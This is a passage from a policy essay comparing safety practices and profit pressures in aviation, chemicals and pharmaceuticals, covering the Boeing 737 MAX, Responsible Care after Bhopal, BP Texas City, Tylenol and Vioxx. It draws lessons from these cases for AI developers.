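| Cost of equipment and staff | $759,000 |
| Fuel saved | $486,000 |
| Engine maintenance saved | $1,000,000 |
| Accident costs saved | $165,000 |

The programme made money, but 90% of the savings were unrelated to accidents. Counting only the savings from fewer accidents, it would have lost almost $600,000 a year. In the adoption condition, the near-term gain *b* was enough to justify the practice without the distant benefit. The accident figure assumes a 1% fall in accident costs, and a 4.6% fall would have covered the programme's full cost. These were preliminary estimates from an FAA contractor, made while the FAA was trying to promote the practice.

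Most American airlines didn't do this analysis, despite the apparent savings. The managers and pilots GAO interviewed feared that the FAA might use the data to punish them, that journalists might obtain it through freedom of information law, and that a victim's lawyer might demand it after a crash. An airline that had recorded a dangerous habit and not yet corrected it could be worse off in court than one that had never checked for it.

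In 1995 the FAA partly eased this fear by promising not to use the data in enforcement. It also began a $5.5 million demonstration project, in which it bought recorders for 15 aircraft at each of three airlines, while the airlines paid for installation and staff. According to the Department of Transportation, a 2001 rule made the promise binding except for criminal or deliberate acts. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025) reports that all major American airlines now have such programmes, although the FAA still doesn't require them. Many other countries do require them for large airliners.

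The crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 in 1996 killed 340 people and led to a White House commission on aviation safety. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team followed in 1997, bringing together airlines, manufacturers, the pilots' union, the FAA and NASA. It worked by consensus and voluntary commitments, and aimed to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80% within ten years. The risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

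The team can't take all the credit. The FAA also mentions new aircraft and regulations, and the enhanced warning system became compulsory during the same decade. There was no similar group of airlines outside the team for comparison. The result is consistent with voluntary cooperation working well, but the regulator could also turn the team's measures into law, and did so with some of the best ones.

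The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the common claim that airlines cooperate on safety because any crash frightens passengers away from all of them. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman reported in 1988 that a fatal crash reduced the value of the airline's shares by about 1% on average, a loss far smaller than the total harm from the crash, and that passengers' demand for tickets reacted little. A better explanation may be that airlines share aircraft types, airports and a regulator. A fault in one airline's aircraft is often in its competitors' aircraft too, and the FAA can ground them all.

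### Are airlines with money troubles less safe?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines had more accidents after less profitable years, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) from the year before. Using the previous year matters because an accident itself reduces profit. Rose also accounted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign flights, the dangers of flying in Alaska, and the general improvement in safety over time.

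An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the link was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link therefore can't be explained entirely by some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

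The effect seemed to come mainly from the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, and suggests this may be because they can raise money more easily or because the FAA watches them more closely. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 followed the same pattern, except that the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, perhaps because they reported more honestly.

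Peter Madsen reached a different conclusion about airlines in serious trouble in a 2013 study in the *Journal of Management*. He examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and 915 accidents, which ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting an aircraft. Accident risk was highest when an airline's profit was very close to its target and fell by 7% for every 10% that profit moved away from the target in either direction, according to a summary by his university, BYU. The pattern also appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

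Both studies imply that an airline becomes safer as its profit rises well above target. Rose's results suggest that an airline doing much worse than usual should be the most dangerous, while Madsen found such an airline relatively safe. Both could be right, because the two samples cover different decades and different kinds of airline, and Rose measured profit itself while Madsen measured the distance from a target. An airline may cut maintenance because it has no money, or because a small saving would get it to its target.

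Madsen's result resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries rose at companies that just met analysts' forecasts, but Madsen also found high risk just below the target. He doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit, and thinks people take more risks near a goal without noticing. Applied to AI developers, Rose's study suggests concern about a small developer that is running out of cash, while Madsen's suggests concern about a large one that is slightly behind on its revenue forecast two weeks before the quarter ends.

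### The Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers face a different pressure because they compete for orders that last decades. In December 2010, Airbus began offering the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new design, but in 2011 it learned that American Airlines, a loyal customer for years, was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which had first flown in 1967, and launched the 737 MAX that August.

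The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Democratic staff of the House transportation committee, 2020) concludes that competition with Airbus put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Managers had a countdown clock in a conference room, and the company cut 8,000 hours of planned work on one engineering simulator. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave Boeing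 a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without fully understanding how powerful the system had become.

The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Many of the people checking the design for the FAA were Boeing employees, and in a 2016 survey 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The committee's Republicans did not endorse the report. The manager who ran the MAX programme told investigators that he still considered its development a success.

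One fault in the 737 MAX came from a software error rather than a difficult trade-off. Earlier 737s had a warning message that appeared when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX, but because of the error it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional display. About 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that the alert was not necessary for safety, and planned to fix it in a 2020 software update. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

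In that crash, on 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft the day before, and Indonesian investigators listed the missing message as a contributing factor because it might have led mechanics to the sensor.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed another 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

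The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing around $20 billion. In January 2021 the company also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA, most of it compensation for airlines. Simulator training would have been much cheaper. Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX, so even giving every customer Southwest's discount would have cost about $5 billion.

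Boeing's choices therefore harmed its own shareholders as well as the passengers. This makes short-termism a more plausible explanation for the MAX than for most rushed launches, but it may not be the main one. Even a very impatient company would have fixed MCAS before delivering the first aircraft if its leaders had believed anything like the FAA's estimate. Boeing seems mostly to have underestimated *p*, the probability of harm. Commercial pressure still mattered, because it discouraged the tests and conversations that would have corrected its estimate.

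Boeing's share buybacks are good evidence that it could have afforded a safer design for the 737 MAX, but weaker evidence of why it didn't choose one. Critics often blame the buybacks, which totaled about $43 billion from 2013 to 2019 and in 2018 were nearly three times what Boeing spent on research and development. But Boeing bought back no shares from 2010 to 2012, when it chose to re-engine the 737 and made several of the early decisions about MCAS.

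Executive pay at Boeing also rewarded financial results. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, received $23.4 million for 2018, the year of the first crash. More than half was a bonus that depended mainly on financial measures such as cash flow and earnings per share. When he lost his job in December 2019, he kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. These incentives worked against safety, but no official investigation has traced a particular decision about MCAS to anybody's bonus, and Muilenburg became chief executive only in 2015.

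### What Boeing changed

Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle is too high, and can't overpower the pilots. Boeing also made the warning message work on every MAX and dropped its opposition to simulator training. The board set up a safety committee in 2019, and engineers began to report to the chief engineer instead of to managers of individual aircraft programmes. Congress tightened the FAA's control over Boeing employees who do certification work and made the FAA require manufacturers to have safety management systems.

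These reforms did not reach the whole company. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal. In February 2024, an expert review that Congress had ordered before the accident reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and its other staff on safety culture.

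Boeing then changed the annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division so that safety and quality determined 60% of the award. Previously, financial results had determined 75%, and safety and quality had shared the remaining 25% with other operational goals. The FAA's production cap was probably more powerful. The agency barred Boeing from making more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until its quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Under such a cap, better work lets the company sell more aircraft within months, so even managers focused on short-term results have reason to improve quality. Because the bonus changes and the cap were introduced together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

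### Where AI developers resemble aircraft makers and airlines

The contest between Boeing and Airbus looks a lot like the one between AI developers. A few companies sell similar products, a rival's launch can force a company to respond in a hurry, and the company's own staff do much of the safety assessment. Boeing agreed to a discount that it would owe if regulators required more pilot training, and it is easy to imagine a similar term in a contract for an AI system. The 737 MAX case is a reason to look for safety tests where a bad result would be expensive for the developer to act on.

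AI developers could also copy the reporting scheme. A trick that makes one company's model ignore its safeguards may work on its competitors' models, just as the approach to Dulles was a hazard for more than one airline. At present, a company that notices a near miss could keep it to itself if the law doesn't count it as an incident. A neutral organisation could receive the reports and remove the names, but there are so few leading developers that hiding which one had sent a report would be much harder than in aviation.

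AI lacks other conditions that helped aviation. An airliner crash is obvious and investigators can usually find its cause, whereas a model's part in a cyberattack can stay hidden. Airlines also make millions of similar flights a year in aircraft that stay in service for decades, so a lesson from 1974 can still save lives in 1994. But a lesson about one AI model may be out of date within a year.

The FAA also has far more power over aviation than American states have over AI. It must approve an aircraft before anyone can sell it, and it can ground a whole fleet in a day. Many of aviation's voluntary practices developed under that threat.

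Aviation could improve its safety practices after disasters, but that approach may not be enough for AI. The Tenerife crash killed 583 people, and airlines had years to change their training before the next comparable accident. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, better practices afterwards would come too late for millions of people. For harms on that scale, the most useful precedent is flight-data analysis, which airlines adopted without waiting for a crash. They adopted it largely because it saved money on fuel and engine repairs, but six more weeks of testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge offers a developer no comparable saving.

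## Chemicals: self-regulation after Bhopal

In the 1980s, chemical trade associations wrote a programme called Responsible Care and made every member company commit to it. This was more ambitious than the airlines' approach of adopting practices one at a time. It is an example of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members. American plants also had to publish their toxic emissions, so researchers could check whether members behaved better than other companies.

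| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Explosion at Flixborough, England | Disaster |
| July 1976 | Dioxin release near Seveso, Italy | Disaster |
| 1979 | Canadian association's one-page statement on Responsible Care | Voluntary |
| 1982 | European directive on major hazards | Legal duty |
| December 1984 | Gas leak at Bhopal, India | Disaster |
| January 1985 | Canadian association makes Responsible Care compulsory for members | Self-regulation |
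| 1985 | American engineers set up a process-safety centre | Voluntary |
| 1986 | American law on disclosing chemicals and emissions | Legal duty |
| 1988 | American association adopts Responsible Care | Self-regulation |
| 1992 and 1996 | American rules on process safety and accident planning | Legal duty |

### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

In spring 1974, managers at the Flixborough plant, which made an ingredient of nylon, removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. No qualified engineer had properly designed the pipe. It failed on 1 June, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Two years later, a plant near Seveso released highly toxic dioxin over nearby towns. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive that required companies to identify their major hazards, plan for emergencies and inform local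 residents.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal. Methyl isocyanate is a poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. The refrigeration unit meant to keep the tank cool was off, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was overwhelmed, and the flare meant to burn it was out of service. Estimates of the death toll range from about 2,000 to 20,000, with the higher figures including later deaths. Union Carbide has always said that a worker let the water in deliberately, but sabotage would not explain why the safety systems failed to contain the gas.

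The company settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people exposed to the gas. The share of the harm that the company bore, *s* in the adoption condition, was therefore small.

### What Canadian companies had agreed before Bhopal

Responsible Care existed in Canada before Bhopal, but Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe the 1979 version as a one-page statement of good intentions that bound nobody. A dozen companies signed it in 1983, and the signed principles appeared in print in February 1984, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Our History*. The association's *History of Responsible Care® Canada* reports that 96% of its members had signed by the time of Bhopal. Some companies had hesitated because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold the companies to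 the statement after an accident.

Canadian companies adopted the principles of Responsible Care before Bhopal, but they adopted most of its specific practices afterwards. In January 1985 the association voted unanimously to make the programme a condition of membership. An advisory panel of outsiders first met in 1986 and reviewed successive drafts of what became six codes with 152 requirements. In 1993 outsiders checked for the first time whether companies were complying.

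Environment Canada's *Bhopal Aftermath Review* (1986) reported that most chemical companies already had their own programmes for auditing safety. After Bhopal, the association surveyed these programmes and wrote a standard safety assessment for its members' plants.

Even the early principles were partly a response to accidents elsewhere. Seveso and the discovery of buried chemical waste at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. In November 1979 a train carrying chlorine and other chemicals derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto, and more than 200,000 people had to leave their homes. Dow's Canadian business found in the early 1980s that people living within six kilometres of its plants judged the company by its own conduct, while people further away judged it by the industry's. The Canadian government was also reviewing its law on toxic substances,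 and the association hoped that voluntary action would forestall stricter rules.

AI developers published their first frontier safety frameworks before any AI disaster comparable to Bhopal. The Canadian case suggests that the date a commitment gains specific requirements and outside checks is more informative than the date companies sign it.

### The laws that followed

In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, where companies share methods for preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Process safety means preventing these rare, large accidents rather than the falls and cuts that account for many workplace injuries.

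That August, a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked toxic gas and sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year, Congress passed a law that required companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held. Many factories also had to report their yearly emissions to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

Rules on how to run a plant safely took longer. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process-safety rule in 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal. By then an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers. The rule requires companies to analyse their hazards, maintain critical equipment and investigate near misses. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency added a rule on accidents that could harm people outside the plant.

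The American version of Responsible Care came after the disclosure law and before the rules on process safety. The Chemical Manufacturers Association took up the Canadian idea in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry needed a better reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

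### Codes without inspectors

Every member of the American association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the safe use of products by customers.

The codes listed actions for companies to take but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Many frontier safety frameworks are similarly vague.

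Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the late 1990s. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking an agreement. Antitrust law also worries AI developers who want to slow down together.

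The Canadian association put more pressure on its members. Chief executives met in regional groups every quarter and had to report their progress to their peers. From the mid-1990s, teams that included industry experts, a member of the advisory panel and someone from the local community checked each company. The association asked one company to leave for neglecting the programme's public outreach requirements.

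Responsible Care also had to compete with demands for quick profit. Moffet and colleagues write that investors and banks paid little attention to the long-term value of environmental spending, and that companies often judged managers on short-term results. Small companies had the least reason to take part, because they had less money to spare and cared less about the industry's image. But some benefits came quickly. One company reported that its banks had lowered its interest rates because they considered it a safer borrower.

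### Why weak companies join

Suppose membership is worth $5 million a year to a chemical company because regulators and neighbours trust it more. Following the codes would cost a clean company $3 million a year and a dirty one $8 million, while filling in the forms without changing anything would cost either of them $500,000.

| Company | Yearly gain if it does the work | Yearly gain if it only fills in the forms |
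|---|---|---|
| Clean | $2m | $4.5m |
| Dirty | −$3m | $4.5m |

If inspectors make sure that members do the work, only the clean company joins, and the public can learn something useful from membership. Without inspectors, both companies join and neither does the work. Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the companies it should keep out. The members' failure to do the work is moral hazard, which insurers also face. Eventually the public may notice that membership means little, and the $5 million will shrink for everyone.

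A dirty company may value membership more than a clean one does. After an accident, it can tell a court that it was following the industry's accepted practice. King and Lenox describe this as a form of insurance.

King and Lenox found that companies which polluted more than others of their size and industry were more likely to be members in 1990. So were large companies, well-known companies, and those that mainly made chemicals. This is weaker evidence of opportunism than it seems, because many of these companies had belonged to the association before the programme existed and had to adopt the codes to stay in. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also tended to be dirtier, but so did those that left, and King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join.

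### Did members become cleaner and safer?

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing their output. But new laws and government programmes contributed to the fall, and there is no comparison group to show how much of it Responsible Care caused.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of alcohol, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

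The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half, but members did not improve faster than non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. Members improved significantly more slowly in some tests, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. Their evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than their evidence that it slowed improvement.

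The programme may have pushed non-members to improve by making them look bad in comparison. In that case, comparing the two groups would understate its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly.

Companies that choose to join Responsible Care may differ from others in ways researchers can't observe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect how much its plants pollute. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of that decline.

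The same researchers found much better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

This contrast also appears in companies backed by investment funds, where injuries fell but emissions were no lower. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Membership may also have reduced the outside pressure to cut pollution.

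Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used pressure from pollution regulators to predict which companies would join, and their accident result depends on the assumption that this pressure did not affect accidents directly. That assumption is questionable, because a company that replaces leaking valves to satisfy a pollution inspector may also prevent a fire. Some of the reduction in accidents attributed to the programme would then be due to the regulators.

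Economists still disagree about how well voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some researchers who consider them quite effective and others who think they have no effect or make matters worse.

In the 2000s the American association began to require certification by outside auditors. The studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use data from before this change, so their results should not be applied to the stricter programme. Andrew King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He had an interest in that conclusion, and there is less evidence on the certified programme than on the earlier version. A good test would compare changes in members' emissions with changes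 at other companies over the same years, because a fall after certification could reflect the industry's long-term improvement.

Like New York's emissions tests, certification works only if the auditor can afford to fail a client. King and Lenox thought self-regulation needed penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They pointed to the body that American nuclear plant owners set up after Three Mile Island. It twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also concluded that the chemical industry's programme had serious weaknesses when it operated alone.

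### When one company's accident lowers its competitors' shares

Chemical companies share a reputation, so an accident at one can harm the others. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this harm through share prices. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of 735 companies with chemical operations, they calculated how far the share price five days after an accident differed from what movements in the whole stock market would predict.

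| Period | Average fall in the shares of other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

A company worth $10 billion loses $110 million when its value falls 1.1% because of another company's accident. An average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its value. The best evidence that self-regulation can benefit shareholders within days instead of decades is that it prevented the wider losses.

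Memories of Bhopal were fading and new safety laws were coming into force, which could also have caused the improvement. But Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not explain it. They also found that, before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other companies' share prices more than an accident at a non-member did. This difference disappeared after the programme began. General changes in the law or in public opinion would not easily explain this change, although members may have differed from other companies in ways that changed over time.

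Members' own shares were no better protected than non-members'. When a member had an accident, the programme reduced the damage to all chemical companies, members or not. A company could therefore free-ride by staying out, saving the cost and still enjoying much of the benefit. In the adoption condition, *b* includes only the near-term gain to the company itself, so a practice can be profitable for the industry's shareholders as a group but not for the company that adopts it. An investment fund that owns shares in every large chemical company, however, has good reason to want them all to take part.

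Companies joined anyway. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) found evidence that they did so to sustain a programme that benefited the whole industry, not for gains reserved for members. This motive is most plausible for very large companies, whose share of any improvement in the industry's reputation may cover their costs even if others contribute nothing. Free-riding should be less of an obstacle in the AI industry, which has only a few leading developers, than it was among more than a thousand chemical companies.

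Investors may have reacted less to accidents because plants had become safer, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's work suggests. But Barnett and King think better communication is the more likely explanation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. If this is the main reason, the programme may have weakened one of the financial incentives to prevent accidents, because competitors have a reason to press a company to improve if they expect its next accident to lose them money. Barnett and King didn't measure how much companies told the public, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

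### The Texas City refinery explosion

Legal duties and voluntary codes did not prevent a major accident at one of the world's largest oil companies. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They overfilled a tower, partly because a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling when it was rising. Liquid overflowed into an old drum that vented straight into the air, and its vapour exploded. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15 contract workers, who were in or near temporary offices close to the drum.

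The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, concluded in 2007 that cost-cutting and pressure to keep up production had made the refinery less safe. In 1999, after BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP's chief executive called for a 25% cut in fixed costs. Executives asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget, although much of the refinery was in poor repair. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare that would have burned escaping vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option.

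Bonuses at the refinery depended much more on costs than on safety, and the safety portion was based on the rate of recorded injuries. In 2004 that rate was low for the industry, even though three workers died at the site that year. A company can reduce recorded injuries with better gloves and handrails while its alarms and pressure-relief systems deteriorate, so the injury rate gave managers little warning of an explosion.

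At the board's urging, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007 that the company had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence of good process safety. It also found that BP tended to focus on the short term, but it lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs. Both investigations found that BP neglected process safety, but the board put more of the blame on the budget cuts.

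The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, far more than a connection to a flare would have cost. Even an owner who cared only about money should have wanted the connection, so short-termism is a plausible explanation. It is harder to show that the budget cuts as a whole hurt shareholders, because BP also saved money at refineries that did not explode. But the incentives were clearly poorly timed, because six years passed between the first order to cut costs and the explosion, long enough for a manager to collect several yearly bonuses for saving money. An annual cost target can encourage the same kind of cuts as the earnings targets that were associated with higher pollution at other companies.

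OSHA's process-safety rule had applied to the refinery since the 1990s, but the Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had carried out few of the thorough, planned inspections that could have revealed the problems. Like the early Responsible Care codes, the rule relied heavily on the company to check itself.

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake with injury rates if it tied bonuses to the number of offensive answers users report. Staff could improve that figure without learning whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

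## Pharmaceuticals: safety practices before and after drug disasters

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. Congress built this system mainly through two laws, which it passed in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide. Doctors already used the drug safely in tablet form to treat streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and began shipping it in early September (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*,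 1981).

The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. But selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

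Some companies already took more care. Merck had opened a research institute in 1933 where scientists tested new drugs on animals. The American Medical Association had a council that examined drugs, and its journal advertised only the drugs the council accepted. Massengill sold the elixir without this approval. Testing took time, and doctors and patients could not easily tell whether a company had done it, so it gave a company little advantage over competitors that skipped it.

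Massengill had a reason to avoid poisoning its customers, since deaths were certain to damage its reputation. Its owner said that nobody at the company could have foreseen them. If he was sincere, the company had put *p*, the probability of harm, at zero. Greater patience would then not have led it to test, but a legal duty to test works even when a company suspects no danger.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the act. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths. The new law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

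### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1938 law prevented a much larger disaster more than twenty years later. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when an American company, Merrell, asked to sell it in the United States, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, did not trust the company's safety data and kept asking for more. Merrell withdrew its application after the link to birth defects became clear.

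However, the law barely regulated drugs that companies were still testing. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in what was officially a clinical trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and officials later attributed 17 birth defects in the United States to the drug.

Congress again had a drug bill waiting, and passed it in October 1962. The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA more control over trials. Previously, a company could normally start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for FDA approval.

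### Why sealed packaging spread within months

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol laced with cyanide. The poisoner had probably tampered with the bottles after they reached the shops. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million at retail. Tylenol had provided 17% of the company's net income in 1981, according to Fortune (2024). Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 37% to 7%, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022).

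On 5 November, the FDA announced packaging rules and gave makers of capsules and liquids three months to comply. All of them met the deadline, according to Freedonia Group's *40th Anniversary of the Tylenol Murders*. Johnson & Johnson moved very fast, presenting a new package on 11 November, six weeks after the first deaths, with a glued box, a plastic band around the bottle's neck and a foil seal under the cap. By then it already knew that it and its competitors would have to seal their bottles, although Media Shower, a marketing blog, describes the FDA as later making the company's idea compulsory for everyone.

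Tylenol regained more than 30% of the market within a year, according to Media Shower. The Los Angeles Times article *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product* reports that it recovered its lead among non-aspirin painkillers after a publicity campaign that cost more than $100 million.

The new packaging was an easy commercial decision. Fortune (1982) put the painkiller market at $1 billion a year, so losing 30 percentage points of market share meant losing roughly $300 million in yearly sales. At an illustrative five cents a bottle, sealing 31 million bottles would cost about $1.6 million. The recall was a bigger financial risk, but it would roughly pay for itself if it restored the lost sales four months sooner.

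This case had several features that safety decisions usually lack. The benefit arrived within months, and the company kept most of it. Customers could see the seal, and it addressed exactly what they feared. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company, told Retro Report, "Trust was lost in the packaging", not in the medicine. The FDA's rule also stopped competitors from saving money by leaving the seals off. Because a criminal had caused the deaths, Johnson & Johnson could fix the problem without admitting that its product was dangerous.

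Before the murders, the same seals would have earned the company almost nothing, because few customers worried about tampering. The near-term gain *b* in the adoption condition was large only because seven people had died. Tampering was still possible with the seals. In February 1986, a woman in New York State died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules.

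### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 with the FDA's approval, and patients had no way to see its danger. In June 2000 Merck gave the FDA the results of the VIGOR trial, in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The difference could mean that Vioxx harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it, and Merck favoured the second explanation.

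A trial designed to measure heart risk could have helped settle the matter. Saunders Lawyers' *Recall Timeline* reports that Merck executives rejected such a study in May 2000, noting that "the implied message is not favorable". A law firm selected this evidence, and such a short quotation may leave out other reasons. In February 2001 a panel of FDA advisers recommended a warning about heart risk, which reached the label in April 2002. By 2003 Vioxx was bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

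The answer finally came when Merck was testing whether Vioxx could also prevent growths in the bowel, which might have given the drug a new market. Patients who had taken Vioxx for 18 months or longer had nearly twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Merck voluntarily withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Its shares fell 27% that day, which wiped out $25 billion of market value according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004), or almost $27 billion according to the Los Angeles Times.

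The withdrawal also cut Merck's expected profit for the year by 50 to 60 cents a share, from an earlier forecast of $3.11 to $3.17, according to the Taipei Times (2004). Merck's managers accepted this once the evidence was clear. Commercial pressure seems more likely to have mattered in the four years before, when the evidence was ambiguous and a new study could only have made it clearer.

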